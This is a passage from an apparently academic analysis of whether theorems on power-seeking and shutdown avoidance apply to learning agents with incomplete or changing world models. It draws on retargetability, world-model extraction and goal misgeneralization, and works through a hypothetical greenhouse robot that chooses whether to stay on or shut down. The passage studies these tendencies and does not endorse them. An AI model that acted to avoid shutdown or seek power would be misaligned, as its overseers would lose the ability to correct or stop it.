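In both problems, the agent learned optimal behavior despite its poor start. The agent that discarded its old knowledge was slower in both, though it also learned optimal behavior in Coffee Robot. The first agent uses its old conclusions about how the world works as a starting assumption for the larger model, and gives some probability to the new variable mattering. It also keeps its old estimate of each state's value, assuming the new variable makes no difference until experience shows otherwise.

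This last step copies old values, just like the step that kept the greenhouse robot's tendency from changing. Here the copying does no lasting harm because the copied values are only estimates, and the agent corrects them using the rewards it later receives.

A new variable splits old states according to its values, and the agent never drops a variable. Every discovery in this model therefore either adds an action or refines the existing states. In *MDPs with Unawareness*, the agent also only adds states and actions. Neither result shows whether an agent that reorganizes its concepts will eventually model the world accurately.

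### Near-optimal value and the choice of action

Learning theorems guarantee that an agent will get nearly the best possible reward, but transfer requires predicting which action it takes. When another action is almost as good as the optimal one, an agent can take it and still get nearly the best reward. In Coffee Robot, the optimal policy fetches an umbrella, but the agent with the most tolerant expert never learned that this was possible, and it will not fetch one however long it runs. Because an umbrella adds little reward, the expert never mentioned it, and the agent got nearly as much reward as the others.

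In the greenhouse, suppose rewards are again drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and each robot knows all eight end states and may choose any whose reward is within ε of the highest. With ε = 0.1, the share of robots that stay on could be anywhere from 0.59 to 0.88, depending on how they choose among these end states. A majority is certain to stay on only while ε is below about 0.16. In an orbit whose rewards all lie within ε of each other, every choice is near-optimal, so near-optimality favors neither staying on nor shutting down. Near-optimality alone therefore doesn't establish a tendency that must hold in every orbit, though it is enough for goals that give the options clearly different values.

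### Discoveries that come too late

A larger difficulty is that an agent may make an irreversible choice before discovering something that would have changed its decision. Suppose the greenhouse's owner will scrap the robot if it shuts down this autumn. With its original coarse model, the robot shuts down with probability 0.74. If it does, it never learns that it could have chosen among six outcomes, though it might well have stayed on had it known.

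One could reply that a sensible robot would explore before choosing. Suppose it can explore for as long as it likes without penalty, and that a single discovery would let it tell all six outcomes apart and know how to reach them. If the chance of discovery on each attempt is the one in Example 4.1, the probability that the robot has made the discovery after t attempts is t/(2(t + 1)). It stays on with probability 3/4 if it has made the discovery and 19/72 if it hasn't. The table compares this search with the one in which D(1, t) is 1/(t + 1).

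| Attempts before choosing | Discovery made, D = 1/(t + 1)² | Stays on | Discovery made, D = 1/(t + 1) | Stays on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.26 | 0 | 0.26 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| 10 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.91 | 0.71 |
| 34 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.97 | 0.74 |
| No limit | approaches 0.50 | approaches 0.51 | approaches 1 | approaches 0.75 |

In the harder search, the robot needs 34 attempts just to become as likely to stay on as to shut down, and unlimited exploration brings the probability only to

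1/2 × 3/4 + 1/2 × 19/72 = 73/144, or about 0.51

A single attempt in the easier search does as well. Both searches have the same true end states, and the same theorem applies to them. The difference between 0.51 and 0.75 comes entirely from how discoveries happen, which the theorem doesn't describe.

The limit would be about 0.54 if the robot had an independent reward for each state in its model, and 1/3 if it copied its old values. The calculation also assumes that the robot is willing to keep exploring, which depends on how it values discoveries before it makes them.

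Optimism like that of R-MAX would change the robot's choice, though not to 3/4. A robot that has spent every winter switched off has never tried staying on, so if it assumes that anything unfamiliar gives the maximum reward, it always stays on. By the same rule, a robot that has spent every winter running would shut down, and the owner would scrap it. An optimistic agent's first choice depends on what it hasn't tried yet, not on how many end states each option leads to.

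### How the guarantees treat shutdown

The theorems about avoiding shutdown require a terminal state, so it matters what the learning theorems guarantee in an environment with one.

Brafman and Tennenholtz define the value of a policy as the average reward it earns from the worst possible starting state. *MDPs with Unawareness* uses the same definition. If shutdown is a terminal state, it is also a possible starting state, and every policy that starts there earns only the reward for being shut down. So the standard the agent has to meet is no higher than that reward. In the greenhouse, if all eight end states are terminal, the standard is the reward of the worst one, and the robot meets that standard whatever it does. Brafman and Tennenholtz defend the definition by arguing that an agent without prior knowledge can't be expected to guess the right action in a state it will never see again.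 They add that their results are mainly of interest where every state remains reachable from every other, a condition that rules out terminal states.

Kearns and Singh (2002), whose algorithm preceded R-MAX, take a different approach in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*. They point out that an agent that discounts future rewards can't make up for its "youthful mistakes", so they only require that it eventually have a near-optimal policy from whatever state it is then in. An agent that has shut itself down meets this requirement, because all policies are equally good from that state.

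In Innes and Lascarides' experiments, a terminal state only ends an episode. The agent then starts again from a random initial state, keeping everything it has learned. Their proof also requires that the optimal policy always eventually reach a terminal state. To ensure this, they lowered the discount rate in Coffee Robot from 0.9 to 0.8, and in Factory they gave a small reward to terminal states that previously had none. Their guarantee therefore excludes goals for which it is best never to reach a terminal state.

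More recently, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *When a Reinforcement Learning Agent Encounters Unknown Unknowns*, study an agent whose set of actions is fixed but which keeps reaching states it was unaware of. The agent gives each new state the average value of the states it already knows, then learns from experience. They prove that its average loss per episode goes to zero. But they make stronger assumptions than the earlier work on growing sets of states, namely that every action, in every state, has some chance of leading to every other state, and that the agent returns to its starting point after each episode. Under these assumptions, the agent with high probability learns of every state within the first √T of T episodes, and nothing it does can switch it off for good.

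Zhu and colleagues also assume that undiscovered states are very likely to be worth no more than the average known state. They call this the "homeland condition", by analogy with a spacecraft leaving its home planet. The assumption is a sensible caution about unexplored places. But swapping the rewards of a good known state and a poor undiscovered one may produce a goal that breaks the condition, so their guarantee may not cover some of the rearranged goals that a power-seeking theorem counts.

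Guarantees of this kind avoid irreversible choices for a general reason, which Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) call the "Heaven or Hell" problem in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*. One action leads to high reward forever and another to low reward forever, and nothing in the agent's experience shows which is which. An agent that has to try an action to learn about it can't be sure of choosing well. Plaut and colleagues note that some definitions of success avoid this problem by counting an agent in Hell as successful, since nothing it does there makes any difference.

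Their own solution gives the agent a mentor. The agent asks for help whenever its situation is unlike any it has seen, and otherwise relies on what it learned in similar situations. They prove that its average reward approaches the mentor's while its requests for help become ever rarer, even if there are infinitely many states and some mistakes are permanent. The agent's reward is compared with what the mentor would earn from the same starting point, so an early irreversible mistake counts against the agent.

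For the greenhouse robot, asking a mentor who knows about all six outcomes would immediately bring the probability of staying on to 3/4. A mentor who shares the robot's coarse model would recommend shutting down as often as the robot would have chosen it alone. Transfer therefore depends on the mentor's model when the agent relies on a mentor. Asking a mentor helps when the agent is learning what people already know, as when the tenant asks a neighbor about the window, but it doesn't help with inventions, which nobody knows about yet.

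### Choices the agent can revisit

The defense works better when the agent can revise its choice. Suppose the owner switches the robot back on every spring, so that it faces the same choice each autumn and cares about its average reward over many winters. If it explores as URMAX does, and the sum of its discovery probabilities diverges, it will very probably learn about all six ways of staying on. If its average reward then falls short of the best by at most 0.01, and its favorite outcome is better than any other by at least 0.1, it can choose anything else in at most a tenth of its winters. For three quarters of robots the favorite outcome involves staying on, so here the count over the true states predicts what the robots eventually do. This result is weaker than the shutdown theorems seem to imply, though, because avoiding being switched off for a winter means much less than avoiding permanent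 shutdown.

Even in this setting, the robot has to explore. A robot that does what looks best each autumn, and can learn about the six outcomes only by staying on, never changes its choice. If the better shutdown reward exceeds the average of the other six, it shuts down, gets the reward it expected and does the same next year. If the average is higher, it stays on and learns about all six outcomes. The best of them is worth at least the average, so it continues to stay on. The share of robots that stay on is therefore 0.26 in every winter.

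*Unintended Consequences* (Halpern, Piermont and Vierø, 2026) gives a general account of this trap. It studies an agent with beliefs about what causes what, and defines a *steady state* as a set of beliefs paired with an action that is optimal given those beliefs and whose results give the agent no reason to revise them. In the paper's example, a tribe performs a ritual before dawn every day because its members believe that otherwise the sun won't rise. The sun rises each time, as they expect. Skipping the ritual once would show them their mistake, but they believe that doing so would be disastrous.

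An agent sometimes discovers that its model is wrong. In the other main example, a colonial governor pays a bounty for dead cobras, unaware that people might breed them. He expects the snakes to disappear, but there end up being more than ever. The governor and the tribe both chose the best action according to a false model, but only the governor's choice led to a result his model hadn't predicted. An agent that mistakenly chooses to shut down is in the tribe's position, or a worse one if it never wakes up.

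In an environment without randomness, Halpern, Piermont and Vierø prove that an agent's beliefs and actions eventually reach a steady state, though not necessarily a correct one. With randomness, they may never settle. Suppose an agent is sure that one of two levers pays off three times in four and the other half the time, but doesn't know which is which. In fact, both pay off half the time. Whichever lever it pulls, it gradually comes to believe that the other one is better, so it switches back and forth forever. More evidence doesn't help, because the agent never considers the possibility that both levers pay off half the time.

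The set of actions available to an agent may also change. *Action-Adaptive Continual Learning* (2025) describes a series of tasks in which this set may grow, shrink or be replaced altogether, while the states stay the same. A fixed true MDP can still describe this if we treat the loss of an action as a change of state. But an agent that loses actions while it is learning may have fewer options by the time it understands them. If the greenhouse robot learns about the three levels of watering in the same week that its pump fails, it knows about six outcomes but can't reach all of them.

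## Whether a competent agent's model must match the world

A second defense of transfer starts from an agent's competence, however the agent acquired it. If an agent can reach a wide range of goals, including long and complicated ones, its model can hardly be badly wrong. If the model gets the true transitions right, a theorem over the true states should predict the agent's choices. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove a version of the first step in *General agents contain world models*.

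### Reading a model off an agent's choices

The agents are *goal-conditioned*, which means that their policies choose actions to suit whatever goal they are given. The simplest goals are to be in one of a set of states now, at the next step, or eventually. Longer goals combine these in sequence, and a goal may allow alternatives, such as either repairing a machine in a fixed series of steps or fetching an engineer.

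The *depth* of a goal is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. An agent has *failure rate* δ up to depth n if, for every goal of depth n or less, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. If δ = 0.2 and the best policy achieves a goal 50% of the time, the agent must achieve it at least 40% of the time.

The proof extracts transition probabilities from such an agent by giving it either-or goals. Suppose we want to know how often the greenhouse robot's watering valve jams. We give the robot a goal it can meet in two ways. It can raise its left arm and then have the valve jam at most k times in 25 openings, or it can raise its right arm and then have the valve jam more than k times in 25 openings. The arms don't affect the valve, but the robot's choice of arm shows us which alternative it is pursuing, and an optimal robot pursues the likelier one. As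 we raise k from 0, the robot switches from "more than k" to "at most k" when k reaches the median number of jams. If the valve jams with probability 0.3, the switch comes at k = 7, and we estimate the probability as 7/25, or 0.28.

Repeating this for every state, action and next state gives a complete set of transition probabilities, without anyone looking inside the agent. Theorem 1 limits the error. If P is the true probability and P̂ the estimate, then

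|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Each trial of the valve takes two subgoals and raising an arm takes one, so 25 trials make a goal of depth 51.

### Rare transitions

For an agent that never does worse than the best policy at depth 51, the error is at most 0.1 when the true probability is 0.5. When the true probability is 0.001, the error is at most about 0.006, which is six times the true probability. Richens and colleagues point out that an agent that has limited depth or sometimes fails need not learn transitions this unlikely.

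If the valve jams less than about 2.7% of the time, 25 trials will more likely than not produce no jams. An optimal robot then bets on "at most k" for every k, exactly as it would if the valve never jammed. A jam rate of one in a thousand would not change any of the robot's choices until there were 693 trials, which requires a goal of depth 1,387.

Some inventions are among these rare transitions. A chemist who heats an untested mixture might have one chance in a thousand of producing something useful, and could be very competent at everything else without knowing about that chance. Other inventions follow reliably from an action nobody has thought of, just as climbing out of the tenant's window reliably leads to the fire escape. The limit on the error is zero for a transition with probability 1, so the theorem implies that a competent tenant knows exactly where the window leads. This follows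 only because the theorem assumes the tenant is competent at a set of goals that includes "stand on the fire escape".

In principle, deeper goals solve the problem of rare transitions, because for any failure rate below 1, the error limit shrinks to zero as the depth grows. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) proves that this does not work for real agents, because any agent that is less than optimal exceeds every failure rate below 1 once goals can be arbitrarily deep. Small shortfalls compound, so an agent that does 1% worse than the best policy at each of 500 independent subgoals has less than 1% of the best policy's chance of completing them all. The paper replaces the general guarantee with a local one, in which competence at certain goals guarantees that the agent knows certain transitions but not that it knows the others.

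### One-step goals and a first experiment

A second theorem by Richens and colleagues concerns *myopic* agents, which are competent only at goals they must achieve with their next action. We can't infer anything about the transition probabilities from such an agent's policy, even if it is optimal. This is because all actions in an environment may have the same effects, in which case every policy is optimal for immediate goals, whatever the probabilities are.

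This result weakens the case for transfer less than one might expect, because the optimality premise can hold without an accurate model. To make the best choice for an immediate goal, an agent needs to know which action is most likely to achieve it, but not how likely. Having an accurate model also doesn't make an agent optimal. Richens and colleagues stress that they prove only that the policy contains a model, not that the agent plans with it.

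An experiment tested the extraction procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action had at most five possible results. It used ten agents for each of eleven amounts of experience, from 500 to 10,000 random steps. With goals of depth up to 50, the average error in the extracted probabilities fell from 0.157 for the least experienced agents to 0.034 for the most experienced. For comparison, the possible results of an action had an average probability of at least 0.2. The procedure worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which meant that Theorem 1 guaranteed nothing about any of them.

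The experiment recovered the agents' model, which is encouraging for the procedure. But this is little evidence about whether competence produces a model, because the researchers built these agents to learn an explicit model first and then plan with it.

### Agents that randomize or can't see the state

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the original assumptions: that the agent never randomizes and that it sees the whole state.

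Randomizing lets an agent hide its ignorance. An agent that answers every either-or goal by tossing a coin always gets at least half the best possible chance of success, and its answers reveal nothing. The extended theorem therefore needs a failure rate below 1/2. It also has a looser error limit, which matters most for rare transitions. These are the limits at depth 51 with no failures:

| True probability | Agent that never randomizes | Agent that may randomize |
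|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.100 | 0.176 |
| 0.1 | 0.060 | 0.129 |
| 0.01 | 0.020 | 0.082 |
| 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.066 |

In the last row, the limit for an agent that may randomize is 66 times the probability.

Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough if the agent doesn't randomize. Each goal can be met by only two sequences, such as one jam or n smooth openings in a row. The error then shrinks roughly in proportion to log(n)/n, faster than before. But the simpler goals are worse at exposing rare events. If the chance of a jam is one in a thousand, an optimal robot prefers the smooth openings until n reaches 6,905.

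In the extension to hidden states, Cifuentes proves that a competent agent must know the true transition probabilities even if every state looks the same to it and it can never tell where it is. The best strategy for the either-or goals is to choose an alternative and then move at random, since random movement eventually passes through every state. The agent uses its knowledge only to choose the alternative, and it may achieve the goal without ever finding out that it has. Cifuentes notes that the result might fail if the agent were penalized for taking a long time.

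This is because the goals still refer to the true states. If they referred to the agent's observations, an agent that observes the same thing in every state could be optimal without knowing any of the transition probabilities. It is an open question which transitions one could recover in that case.

### Competence at which goals?

This dependence on how the goals are stated is the main weakness of the defense. Suppose the greenhouse robot has one model state for staying on, and its owner wakes it every spring. It may be perfectly reliable at ending the winter off with the vents open, off with them closed, or on, and at achieving any sequence of these outcomes, however long. If the three model states form an MDP of their own, Theorem 1 implies that the robot knows how to move among them. But the robot still can't tell six end states apart, and if it averages true rewards, it stays on with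 probability 0.26. Exposing this gap would require asking the robot for a goal it can't represent, such as heavy watering with the vents closed.

Richens and colleagues describe a variant of the theorem in which an agent's success is judged by its own model instead of by the world. The same procedure then returns the agent's own model, right or wrong. In the original theorem, the extracted model matches the world only because the agent is assumed to succeed there.

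Granting that assumption in full makes the model almost unnecessary, because an agent with a low failure rate for every goal over the true states already acts almost as an optimal policy would. That is the optimality premise of the transfer argument. Theorem 1 is more useful as a shortcut. Its proof requires competence only at a small family of either-or goals for each transition, yet the resulting model contains enough information to plan for any goal. Someone could therefore test an agent on those goals and infer what it will do in general, provided that the agent uses the information in the model when it pursues other goals.

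*Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) gives the best evidence so far on this shortcut. It studies agents that learn no explicit model, only a value for how good each action is in each state. That value should equal the expected reward at the next step plus the discounted value of what follows. Given the agent's values and the rewards, we can therefore search for transition probabilities that satisfy this equation.

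The researchers trained such an agent to move the tip of a simulated two-jointed arm to any of four positions. The model extracted from the agent was very accurate, with a normalized squared error of 0.00012, even though the agent's value estimates were rough, with an error of 0.57. They then trained policies entirely inside the extracted model, and these did nearly as well as possible on three new goals. One of these goals was to reach a certain speed of rotation, although the original agent had only pursued positions. Across networks of different sizes, agents that earned more reward almost always had more accurate models (the rank correlation between reward and model error was −0.98).

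So the agent had the knowledge to pursue speeds, but the researchers had to do the planning that turned that knowledge into behavior. They also supplied the model's variables (angles and speeds). Their method measures how well an agent's values fit a given set of states, but it can't show that the agent divides the world differently.

A second experiment used a car that has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. One agent was trained on position goals and another on speed goals, and the models extracted from them were about 42 times closer to each other than to the car's true dynamics. Agents with different goals may therefore share a model, including its errors.

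### Agents with a single goal

The power-seeking theorems concern agents that each have one goal, and nobody can ask such an agent either-or questions. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) observes that results like Theorem 1 recover an agent's model by varying a task label that the agent receives as input.

An agent's values for a single goal may leave many of the environment's transitions undetermined. In a maze with a single exit, the value of a cell depends only on its distance from the exit, so the values don't determine which of two equally distant cells an action leads to. But Letcher and colleagues prove that for almost every reward function over a finite deterministic environment, exact values for one goal determine all the transitions. In environments with randomness, their general guarantee requires at least as many goals as states.

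A reward function drawn at random gives each state a different reward, so values can identify the states. If the greenhouse robot's goals could be any arrangement of eight distinct rewards, one goal might be enough to show that it knew all eight end states. A goal that gives the same reward to all six ways of staying on is one of the exceptions that "almost every" allows. Closure over the true states, which transfer needs anyway, would make an agent's model easier to verify. Where closure fails, the values may carry no information about the distinctions the agent is missing.

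### Permanent shutdown

Theorem 1 also assumes that the environment is *stationary* (its transition probabilities never change) and *communicating* (the agent can get from any state to any other). The results about avoiding shutdown require a terminal state. The agent can't leave that state, so the environment isn't communicating and Theorem 1 doesn't apply to it. Cifuentes' extension keeps the assumption.

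The proof relies on this assumption because the agent must return to the same state for repeated trials. If opening the valve could flood the robot's circuits and shut it down permanently, the robot couldn't complete 25 trials that included two floods, because the first would end the trials.

We could try to repair the argument with goals that need only one shutdown. Suppose we offer the robot a choice between being switched off on the first trial and surviving n trials in a row. If the risk is 0.1 per trial, and the robot can always get back to the valve when it survives, an optimal robot chooses survival for n up to 21 and shutdown from 22 on. We could infer the risk from where it switches. But we would have to assume that the robot is good at getting itself permanently switched off when asked, which it can't have practiced. And if all eight winter end states are permanent, the robot only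 ever makes one choice, so we can't test it on long sequences of goals, and it is in much the same position as a myopic agent.

The same assumption also fits poorly with very detailed physical states. A description of every particle in the greenhouse includes the robot's memory of earlier trials, so in practice the robot would never return to exactly the same state. The states have to be rounded, as in the reply to Kauffman, and the rounding must now discard enough detail for situations to recur while keeping whatever makes an invention possible.

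### What trained networks represent

Experiments on networks that learn to predict sequences show that a network can perform well even when its model of the world is inaccurate. Researchers know the true states exactly in these experiments, so they can compare them with the network's model. The results don't contradict Theorem 1, because these networks don't pursue goals in an MDP.

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained networks on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan, using a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. One network learned from shortest routes, one from shortest routes with simulated traffic, and one from random walks. All three almost always gave a legal next turn, and the first found the true shortest path for 97% of new trips. The researchers then ran two tests. The *compression* test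 checks whether a network allows the same continuations after two different routes that have reached the same intersection and are headed for the same destination. The *distinction* test checks whether it finds the continuations that are legal from one situation but not from another.

| Trained on | Legal next turn | Compression | Distinction (recall) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
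| Shortest routes with traffic | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Poor distinction means that the network treats different true states alike, as the coarse greenhouse robot does. Poor compression means that it treats the same true state differently depending on how it was reached. These networks treat an intersection differently depending on how the taxi got there, so they have no model map, which would give each true state a single model state. If an agent's goals depended on model states like these, two routes to one ending could count as two endings, as they did with Ofer's action logger.

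The faults appeared when the researchers forced detours by replacing some of a network's turns with the legal turns it favored least. The network trained on shortest routes completed 66% of its trips when 1% of turns were replaced, and 6% when 10% were replaced. The network trained on random walks still completed 51% when 75% were replaced. Language models had similar faults. GPT-4, now several generations old, solved every fully specified seating puzzle the researchers gave it but scored only 0.21 on compression.

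Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked which distinctions a network carries over to a new task. They trained one on 10 million simulated solar systems, and it predicted planets' positions almost perfectly. They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet. The formulas that best fit its answers were nonsensical and differed between samples of solar systems, although Newton's law holds in all of them.

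When Vafa and colleagues trained a network to reconstruct an Othello board from the moves so far, it often got the board wrong but in a way that left the set of legal next moves right. Networks also tended to group together different boards that allow the same moves. The training task explains why these states are coarser than the true ones, since predicting a legal move requires no finer distinctions. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) proves a general result of this kind. To achieve low average error on a set of prediction tasks, an agent's memory must separate the situations that those tasks separate, provided the tasks include enough clear-cut cases.

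Training data can force a network to learn a finer model. In the 2024 tests, an Othello network trained on artificial games passed both the compression and distinction tests, while one trained on championship games did badly on both. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that a network recovers the structure of the world as far as its data force it to, and that data about what people do and write produce something more like partly inconsistent sketches than a full map. Random play works well because it reaches positions that no expert would. No comparable data exist for inventions, because records of what people have done contain no states that nobody has reached.

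## Theorems that compare outcomes instead of modeled states

Much of the difficulty so far has come from having to describe how an agent represents its options. A theorem can avoid this by leaving out the agent's model and relating only a decision process's inputs to its outputs. Turner and Tadepalli used this approach to move from optimal policies to learned ones, a step that Turner and colleagues had left for future work.

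### Retargetable processes

Suppose someone sets up a robot, lets it learn, and later checks how things turned out. Let θ be the settings they chose, such as a list of rewards. Everything that happens afterward, including the robot's exploration, its mistakes and changes in its concepts, is part of one process. Let A and B be two sets of outcomes with no members in common, and let f(A | θ) be the probability that the process produces an outcome in A when the settings are θ.

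An observer sorts the outcomes into A and B, so the robot doesn't need a concept of either. In the same way, a neighbor can record whether the tenant left by the fire escape, regardless of how the tenant thinks about windows.

A process is *simply retargetable* from A to B if the same permutation φ of the settings makes f(A | φ·θ) less than f(B | φ·θ) for every θ where f(A | θ) is greater than f(B | θ). This definition assumes that every permutation of an allowed setting is also allowed.

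The more general definition drops that assumption. A process is *n-fold retargetable* from A to B if, for each orbit, there are n permutations that each turn any setting that makes A more likely into one that makes B more likely. As with translated goals, the new settings must be allowed, and two different permutations must never produce the same setting, even from different starting points.

Theorem 3.6 then guarantees that every orbit has at least n times as many allowed settings that favor B as favor A.

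The proof counts partners as before. If m settings in an orbit favor A, each permutation turns them into m distinct allowed settings that favor B, and the sets produced by different permutations don't overlap. With n permutations, the orbit therefore contains at least nm settings that favor B.

The count is valid only if the batches never overlap. Turner and Tadepalli construct a process for Pac-Man's three endings whose settings assign the numbers 1, 2 and 3 to the endings in some order. The process picks the ghost for three of the six orders and survival for the other three. In each order that leads to the ghost, swapping the ghost's number with either of the others leads to survival instead. These six swaps produce only three different orders, each of them twice, so the ratio of survival to death is one to one, rather than the two to one it would be if the batches didn't overlap.

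Many processes are retargetable without being optimal. Turner and Tadepalli prove that a process is retargetable if its choices depend only on the expected utilities of the available outcomes, the larger set of outcomes contains n copies of the smaller one, and the swaps leave the whole set of options unchanged. This covers agents that pick at random among good-enough outcomes, agents that usually but not always pick the best, and even agents that minimize reward. With the rewards 10, 5 and 0, a reward-minimizing Pac-Man survives in four of the six arrangements, the same number as a reward-maximizing one. A Pac-Man that heads for the ghost whatever the settings is not retargetable.

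The transfer argument needed symmetry, optimality and closure. Here a single premise, that the whole process is retargetable, replaces all three. A process can be retargetable even if the agent's model is poor and its goals don't cover most true states. But applying the theorems requires showing that the particular process, including the agent's learning, is retargetable.

Turner and Tadepalli do this for a simple learner. The learner has five actions, each with a fixed reward that it doesn't know at the start. In each of 100 trials, it tries something other than its current favorite with probability ε, and afterward it settles on the action that seems best. The chance that it settles on the best action is at least 1 − (1 − ε/4)^100, which is 0.994 when ε is 0.2. Swapping the best action's reward with another's therefore changes the final choice. For any one action, at least four times as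 many reward settings lead the learner to choose a different action as lead it to choose that one. The learner explores at random whatever the rewards are, but it knows from the start that there are five actions.

### Leaving the first room

In Montezuma's Revenge, the guaranteed three-to-one ratio in favor of leaving the first room applies to an agent that already knows how to get every item, but a trained agent has to find the way out.

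DQN, an early deep-learning system for Atari games, never leaves the first room. It scored zero in published tests, from which Turner and Tadepalli infer that it never picked up the key there. The player needs that key to leave, and all the other items are outside. If rewards depend only on the items held, DQN gets zero reward throughout, whatever values the designer assigns. It therefore learns the same behavior every time, and permuting the values cannot get it out of the room.

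Now suppose an algorithm can also explore the three rooms to the right. A player who stays in the first room ends up with a key or nothing. A player who explores can also end up with a sword, or with both. Turner and Tadepalli assume that the items have different positive values, and argue that an agent that stays must value the key more than the sword. Swapping the two values then makes the agent leave the room to get the sword.

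Their argument isn't quite right, because an agent that can get both items would never settle for the key alone. It would leave the room under every goal of this kind. The process would still count as retargetable, since no settings would favor staying and so there would be nothing to reverse. The swap matters if the agent can finish with only one item.

Go-Explore, an algorithm that returns to promising places before exploring further, can play the whole game. Turner and Tadepalli expect it to be even more retargetable, because it finds more of the possible combinations of items and records how to get them. All three algorithms play the same game with the same items, so whether a tendency to leave appears depends on what the algorithm can discover.

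The evidence for these claims varies a good deal:

| Process | Claim about leaving the first room | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the final screen with the highest reward | Very strong tendency to leave | Proved, given that far more screens require leaving |
| Picks the most valuable items, all of positive value | At least three to one for leaving | Proved |
| DQN | Not retargetable | Inferred from a score of zero |
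| Explorer of three more rooms | Retargetable | Informal argument |
| Go-Explore | More retargetable | Expected, not tested |
| Better learning algorithms in general | More retargetable | Speculation |

For the last row, Turner and Tadepalli imagine giving an agent a reward of 1 for the opening position and 0 for everything else. Any reasonable algorithm learns to stay put. If we swap that reward with the one for finishing the game, only an algorithm good enough to finish the game will change its behavior. They suggest that the agents of 2022 were similarly safe because those agents could not learn the long sequences of actions needed to resist their designers.

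The observer can't always tell from the final screen whether a player left the room, because the player might have come back. Turner and Tadepalli therefore count only the screens that a player can't reach without leaving.

The settings must also control the outcomes being compared. At the start of the game, the player has five actions. If swapping settings redirects only the player's first action, the player tends to avoid any particular one of the five. If climbing down the ladder were the only way to survive, such a player would tend to die. So the dispute about which states count becomes one about which settings someone could really vary and what those settings affect.

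Permuting the item values can't redirect a learner if every item is worth zero. With no reward to guide it, the learner tends to stay in the first room by default. Turner and Tadepalli exclude this case from their analysis of learning algorithms.

### Discoveries that depend on the settings

When the rewards change, the agent behaves differently while it learns and may make different discoveries. To check for retargetability, we therefore have to run the whole process again with the permuted settings, rather than swap two rewards in a model the agent has already learned and ask what it would choose. The permuted settings must still lead to B, even though they may change what the agent discovers.

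Two versions of the greenhouse robot show the difference. The settings are eight different rewards, one for each true end state. Both robots begin with two categories for shutting down and one for staying on. The staying-on category covers six end states, and the robots value it at the average of those six rewards.

The first robot explores a fixed number of times before its autumn choice. With probability q, which doesn't depend on the rewards, it discovers all six ways of staying on. If q is more than 1/2, the robot is more likely to stay on than to shut down exactly when the highest reward belongs to one of the six. We can therefore redirect it in three ways, by swapping the rewards of the two shutdown states with those of any of three separate pairs of staying-on states. The process is three-fold retargetable, and in every orbit three quarters of the settings favor staying on. The robot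 may reorganize its concepts any number of times, provided it can finally tell the eight end states apart and reach each one.

The second robot does whatever looks best each autumn and learns about the six outcomes only by staying on. Suppose the eight rewards are 0, 93, 94, 95, 96, 97, 98 and 99. In three quarters of the arrangements, the 0 belongs to one of the six outcomes of staying on. The average reward for staying on is then at most 81, so the robot shuts down. In the remaining quarter, the robot compares the nonzero shutdown reward with the average of the six rewards for staying on, and shuts down in three cases out of seven.

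Altogether, the robot shuts down in six sevenths of the arrangements. A retargetable process can't have such an orbit, so the robot isn't retargetable toward staying on. Moving the 99 to one of the ways of staying on often has no effect, because the robot would have to stay on to find out about it.

The first robot also fails if discovery is too unlikely. In the harder of the two searches, the chance of a discovery stays below one half however long the robot explores. The robot is then always more likely to choose the option that scores higher in its coarse model, unless the options tie. With the eight rewards above, that option is again shutting down in six sevenths of the arrangements. In the easier search, two attempts raise the chance of a discovery to 2/3, which is enough to make the process retargetable.

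When rewards were drawn uniformly, the overall probability of staying on in the harder search approached 0.51, which looked like a very slight tendency to stay on. Counting over orbits gives a different result because it records only which choice is more likely under each arrangement. An arrangement in which the robot stays on with probability 0.51 counts the same as one in which it is certain to stay on.

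Turner and Tadepalli conjecture that, under fairly mild conditions, a process that comes ever closer to one with a power-seeking tendency will show that tendency after a finite time. This would help with an agent that is sure to make the relevant discoveries eventually. It doesn't help in the harder search, because the process there approaches one in which the robot makes the discovery only half the time, and that limiting process also has no general tendency to stay on.

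### Goals that training leaves open

Training shapes the goal an agent ends up with, so *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramár, 2023) applies Turner and Tadepalli's theorem only to goals that fit the agent's training.

They divide the true states into those the agent visited in training and those it didn't. The *training-compatible goal set* contains every reward function for which the trained agent's actions in the visited states are best. Their example is CoinRun, a game in which the coin was always at the end of the level during training. Everything the agent did fits both the goal of reaching the coin and the goal of reaching the end of the level. If the coin is somewhere else, an agent with the goal of reaching the end runs past it.

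Training doesn't determine the rewards of unvisited states, so Krakovna and Kramár permute only those rewards. They then put the agent in a new situation where one action leads to shutdown and the others lead to unvisited states. Some of those states are *recurrent*, meaning the agent can follow a policy that is certain to keep returning it to them.

Let V be the discounted number of times the agent can visit a given recurrent state. Suppose the agent prefers shutdown, which has reward r, to repeated visits to the recurrent state, which has reward u. Krakovna and Kramár count the reward for shutdown once, so r is at least uV. If V is more than 1 and rewards aren't negative, r is generally greater than u. Swapping the two rewards makes the recurrent state worth rV and shutdown worth only u, so shutting down is no longer best.

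The farther away the recurrent state is, the more patient the agent must be. If the agent first gets there on its tenth step and can then stay, V is γ⁹/(1 − γ), which exceeds 1 when γ is above about 0.82. When γ is close enough to 1, V exceeds 1 for every recurrent state the agent can reach. If there are n such states, they give n different swaps, and at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals in each orbit make avoiding shutdown at least as good as shutting down.

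Krakovna and Kramár assume that the agent learns a goal in training and that every goal compatible with that training is equally likely. They also assume that the sets of states and actions are finite, that rewards are never negative, that the agent is patient, and that the new situation can't lead back to any state the agent visited in training.

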